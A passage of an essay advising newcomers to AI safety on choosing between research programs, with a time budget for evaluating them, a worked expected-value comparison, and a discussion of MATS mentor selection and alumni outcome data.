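Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own theories as a "worker ant" for his profession but thinks a dictator should follow the consensus of economists, even if the dictator were Sumner. Nanda similarly tries hard to form his own views, then defers a lot when he makes big decisions.

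Keeping two estimates may be hard. Lewis conceded that most people may be unable to spend their lives on an idea they think is probably wrong, and that groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident. Working on such an idea for a year is easier. A newcomer can work as if a program's main assumption were true until a fixed date, then question it again.

### Sixty hours before joining

A newcomer can learn a lot about two rival programs in about a week and a half of full-time work (around 3% of the working year at stake), or two months of free Saturdays.

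| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the best case for each program and the best critique of it | 12 hours |
| Reproduce one small result from each | 40 hours |
| Talk to someone who left each program and someone who stayed | 4 hours |
| Write down what would change the decision | 2 hours |
| Compare the programs and set a date to decide again | 2 hours |

After reading each document, the newcomer should summarise it in a paragraph and send the summary to someone who holds the view it describes. Nanda relies heavily on paraphrasing because researchers find it easier to correct a summary than to explain everything from the beginning, and because writing one shows newcomers what they haven't understood. He also asks researchers why, concretely, their work reduces the risk from AI. The newcomer can also ask the questions that a funder should put to a program.

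Reproducing a result takes the longest and teaches the most. For the lie detector, the newcomer could train a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small open model, using a few hundred true and false statements, then test it on a kind of lie it hasn't seen. For the proof program, the newcomer could rebuild the proof of one minor theorem, then remove an assumption and see which step fails. An AI model can do much of this quickly, so the newcomer should predict each result first and explain any surprise without help. The exercise also shows which kind of work the newcomer enjoys enough to do for a year.

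People who have left a program can describe things its leaders may not mention, such as how often the mentor cancelled meetings or what happened when somebody doubted the main idea. Author lists on older papers are a good place to find them. Some will have left angry, and those who stayed have reasons to be loyal, so it helps to ask both groups the same factual questions, such as how many of the people who joined three years ago are still there and what the others are doing now.

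For the written part, Nanda suggests setting a timer for an hour and writing out the case for the work along with every counterargument. The newcomer can then add conditions for leaving, such as "I will leave the proof program next December if none of its theorems applies to a trained network and its leader can't say what would have to happen before one does." A friend outside the program should keep a copy. The date should fall before the program asks for a longer commitment, because turning down an extension is easier than resigning.

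Nanda replaced some of this guesswork with short trials. After university he did three internships in a year, on mathematical safety research at FHI, fairness at DeepMind, and interpretability at a third organisation, knowing he could still go into finance. He then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, though he wasn't sure it was the best option.

He now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to an interview with Wiblin, by July 2025 he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. His skills were still useful despite this change. But he is unusually successful, and people whose trials led nowhere seldom write about them.

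### A worked comparison

Suppose a newcomer has offers from the lie detector team and the proof program, and has spent the sixty hours. These are the newcomer's estimates after taking other people's views into account.

| | Lie detector | Proof program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mattering, if it survives the first year | 10% | 15% |
| Time to notice that an approach isn't working | About a month | Six months or more |
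| Supervision | Two hours a week from an experienced mentor | Half an hour a week from a famous one |
| Work done, compared with a well-supervised newcomer | 100% | 80% |
| Skills that are useful elsewhere | 75% | 25% |

The newcomer plans three years ahead and counts a month of work only if the program it was spent on turns out to matter. If a program fails after a year, the newcomer moves to a third program, which has good supervision and a 10% chance of mattering, but must first learn new skills to replace those that don't transfer. This retraining takes three months for someone leaving the lie detector program and nine months for someone leaving the proof program.

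| Expected useful months | Lie detector | Proof program |
|---|---|---|
| The program survives | 36 × 10% = 3.6 | 36 × 80% × 15% = 4.3 |
| The program fails after a year | (24 − 3) × 10% = 2.1 | (24 − 9) × 10% = 1.5 |

The proof program is the better choice if both programs survive the first year, but not if both fail. If they are equally likely to fail in that year, the lie detector program becomes the better choice once the chance of failure is above about 55%.

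Slow feedback lowers this threshold. If the proof program fails after a year but the newcomer takes another six months to notice, only nine useful months remain, and the threshold falls to about 38%. A shorter horizon lowers it too. Someone who thinks only the next two years will count should choose the lie detector if the chance of failure is above 44%, even if they would notice a failure at once.

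The result also depends on how much the newcomer defers to trusted advisers. The newcomer's own estimate for the proof program is 20%, which would put it far ahead if it survived. If the advisers brought that estimate down to 12%, the lie detector program would be slightly ahead even if neither program failed. The chance of mattering is the hardest figure to estimate, so a newcomer who finds two programs close on it can reasonably choose between them on supervision and transferable skills.

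Supervision is easier to find out about. *Picking mentors for research programmes* was written by a participant in the training program MATS who saw how much people's experiences of mentoring differed. It describes choosing a mentor as a trade-off between several qualities. In a 2024 survey by MATS, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

### What training programs publish

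Many newcomers enter AI safety through a training program that pairs them with a mentor for a few months. Selective full-time programs accept about 3–10% of applicants, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). MATS (2026) reports that its fellows work with a mentor for 12 weeks and that about 75% then continue for another 6 to 12 months.

MATS has described how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25. It expected to take 80 fellows, but the 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 in total. Twelve outside advisors rated the applicants, mostly those in the advisors' own research areas, and the median applicant received four reviews. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also took some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research and offset its advisors' possible biases.

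MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which its staff choose advisors, who choose mentors, who choose fellows. A critic objected that outsiders couldn't check the chain without knowing who the advisors were, and MATS later named some of them. Most ratings came from specialists in the mentor's own area, so they are better evidence that the mentor is respected in that area than that the area matters. The ratings also aren't independent of the main funder's opinion, because Coefficient Giving was among MATS's donors in 2024 and some of its staff mentor MATS fellows.

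Rejection by a program like this is weak evidence about a newcomer's ability. About 2,200 people applied to MATS (2026) for about 120 places in summer 2026. An unsigned analysis of its data found that application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores predicted who got in, but not those ratings. Mentors rated only the people MATS had accepted, so applications may be more informative about the whole pool than these figures suggest.

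The published outcomes look impressive. MATS reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. Anthropic reports that over 65% of the fellows in its four-month program have published work from it, and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time.

Surveys of alumni can miss the people who did less well. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, including 29% independently. But only 46% of alumni replied, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were, to about 90%, if all of them were.

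Even a complete survey wouldn't show what the program caused. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. As Thomas-Walters points out, people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, so a program may be crediting its training with results that come from choosing the right people.

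Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out, since the two groups should be very similar. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program aims to speed people into safety careers, not to be the only reason they get hired. Someone who works with ML4Good, another training program, objected that this comparison would miss the few exceptional participants who account for most of a program's value. Those participants matter to a funder, but a typical newcomer who is unsure whether to give up a job for a fellowship would learn more from the borderline applicants.

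Alumni's accounts of how a program helped them are also informative. Of the 123 respondents to a 2025 survey, 32 credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with providing professional connections, and 21 with a reference from their mentor. According to the survey analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

### How newcomers go wrong

A newcomer may stay in their first mentor's circle because they depend on the mentor for a reference and for introductions to employers, who are often the mentor's friends. In the MATS data, references from AI safety organisations were the type of reference most strongly linked to selection. This dependence gives the newcomer good reasons not to disagree with the mentor, and they may end up in what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. It helps to talk monthly with somebody from a rival program and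 to have a second referee who doesn't depend on the mentor.

Newcomers also mistake prestige for evidence. Nanda warns against adopting the opinions of people just because they are charismatic or well credentialed, and suggests asking whether those people would find out if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, who discover when their proofs fail. He would also trust a Cambridge mathematician about a theorem, but not about how best to teach it. By the same reasoning, a famous interpretability researcher deserves more trust about whether an experiment worked than about whether interpretability will matter in ten years. A famous researcher may also have very little time for a newcomer.

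The third temptation is to choose only projects that produce quick papers. MATS decides whether to extend a fellowship partly by what the fellow produces in the first 12 weeks, and an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal in its selection data. A short project is a sensible start, because a newcomer needs feedback and something to show the next employer. But a newcomer who chooses only short projects will follow the rest of the field towards problems where progress is easy. Before starting a second project, they can ask which harder problem it leads to. Nanda recommends that researchers spend about 10% of their time on such questions in the long run, and more before a big career decision.
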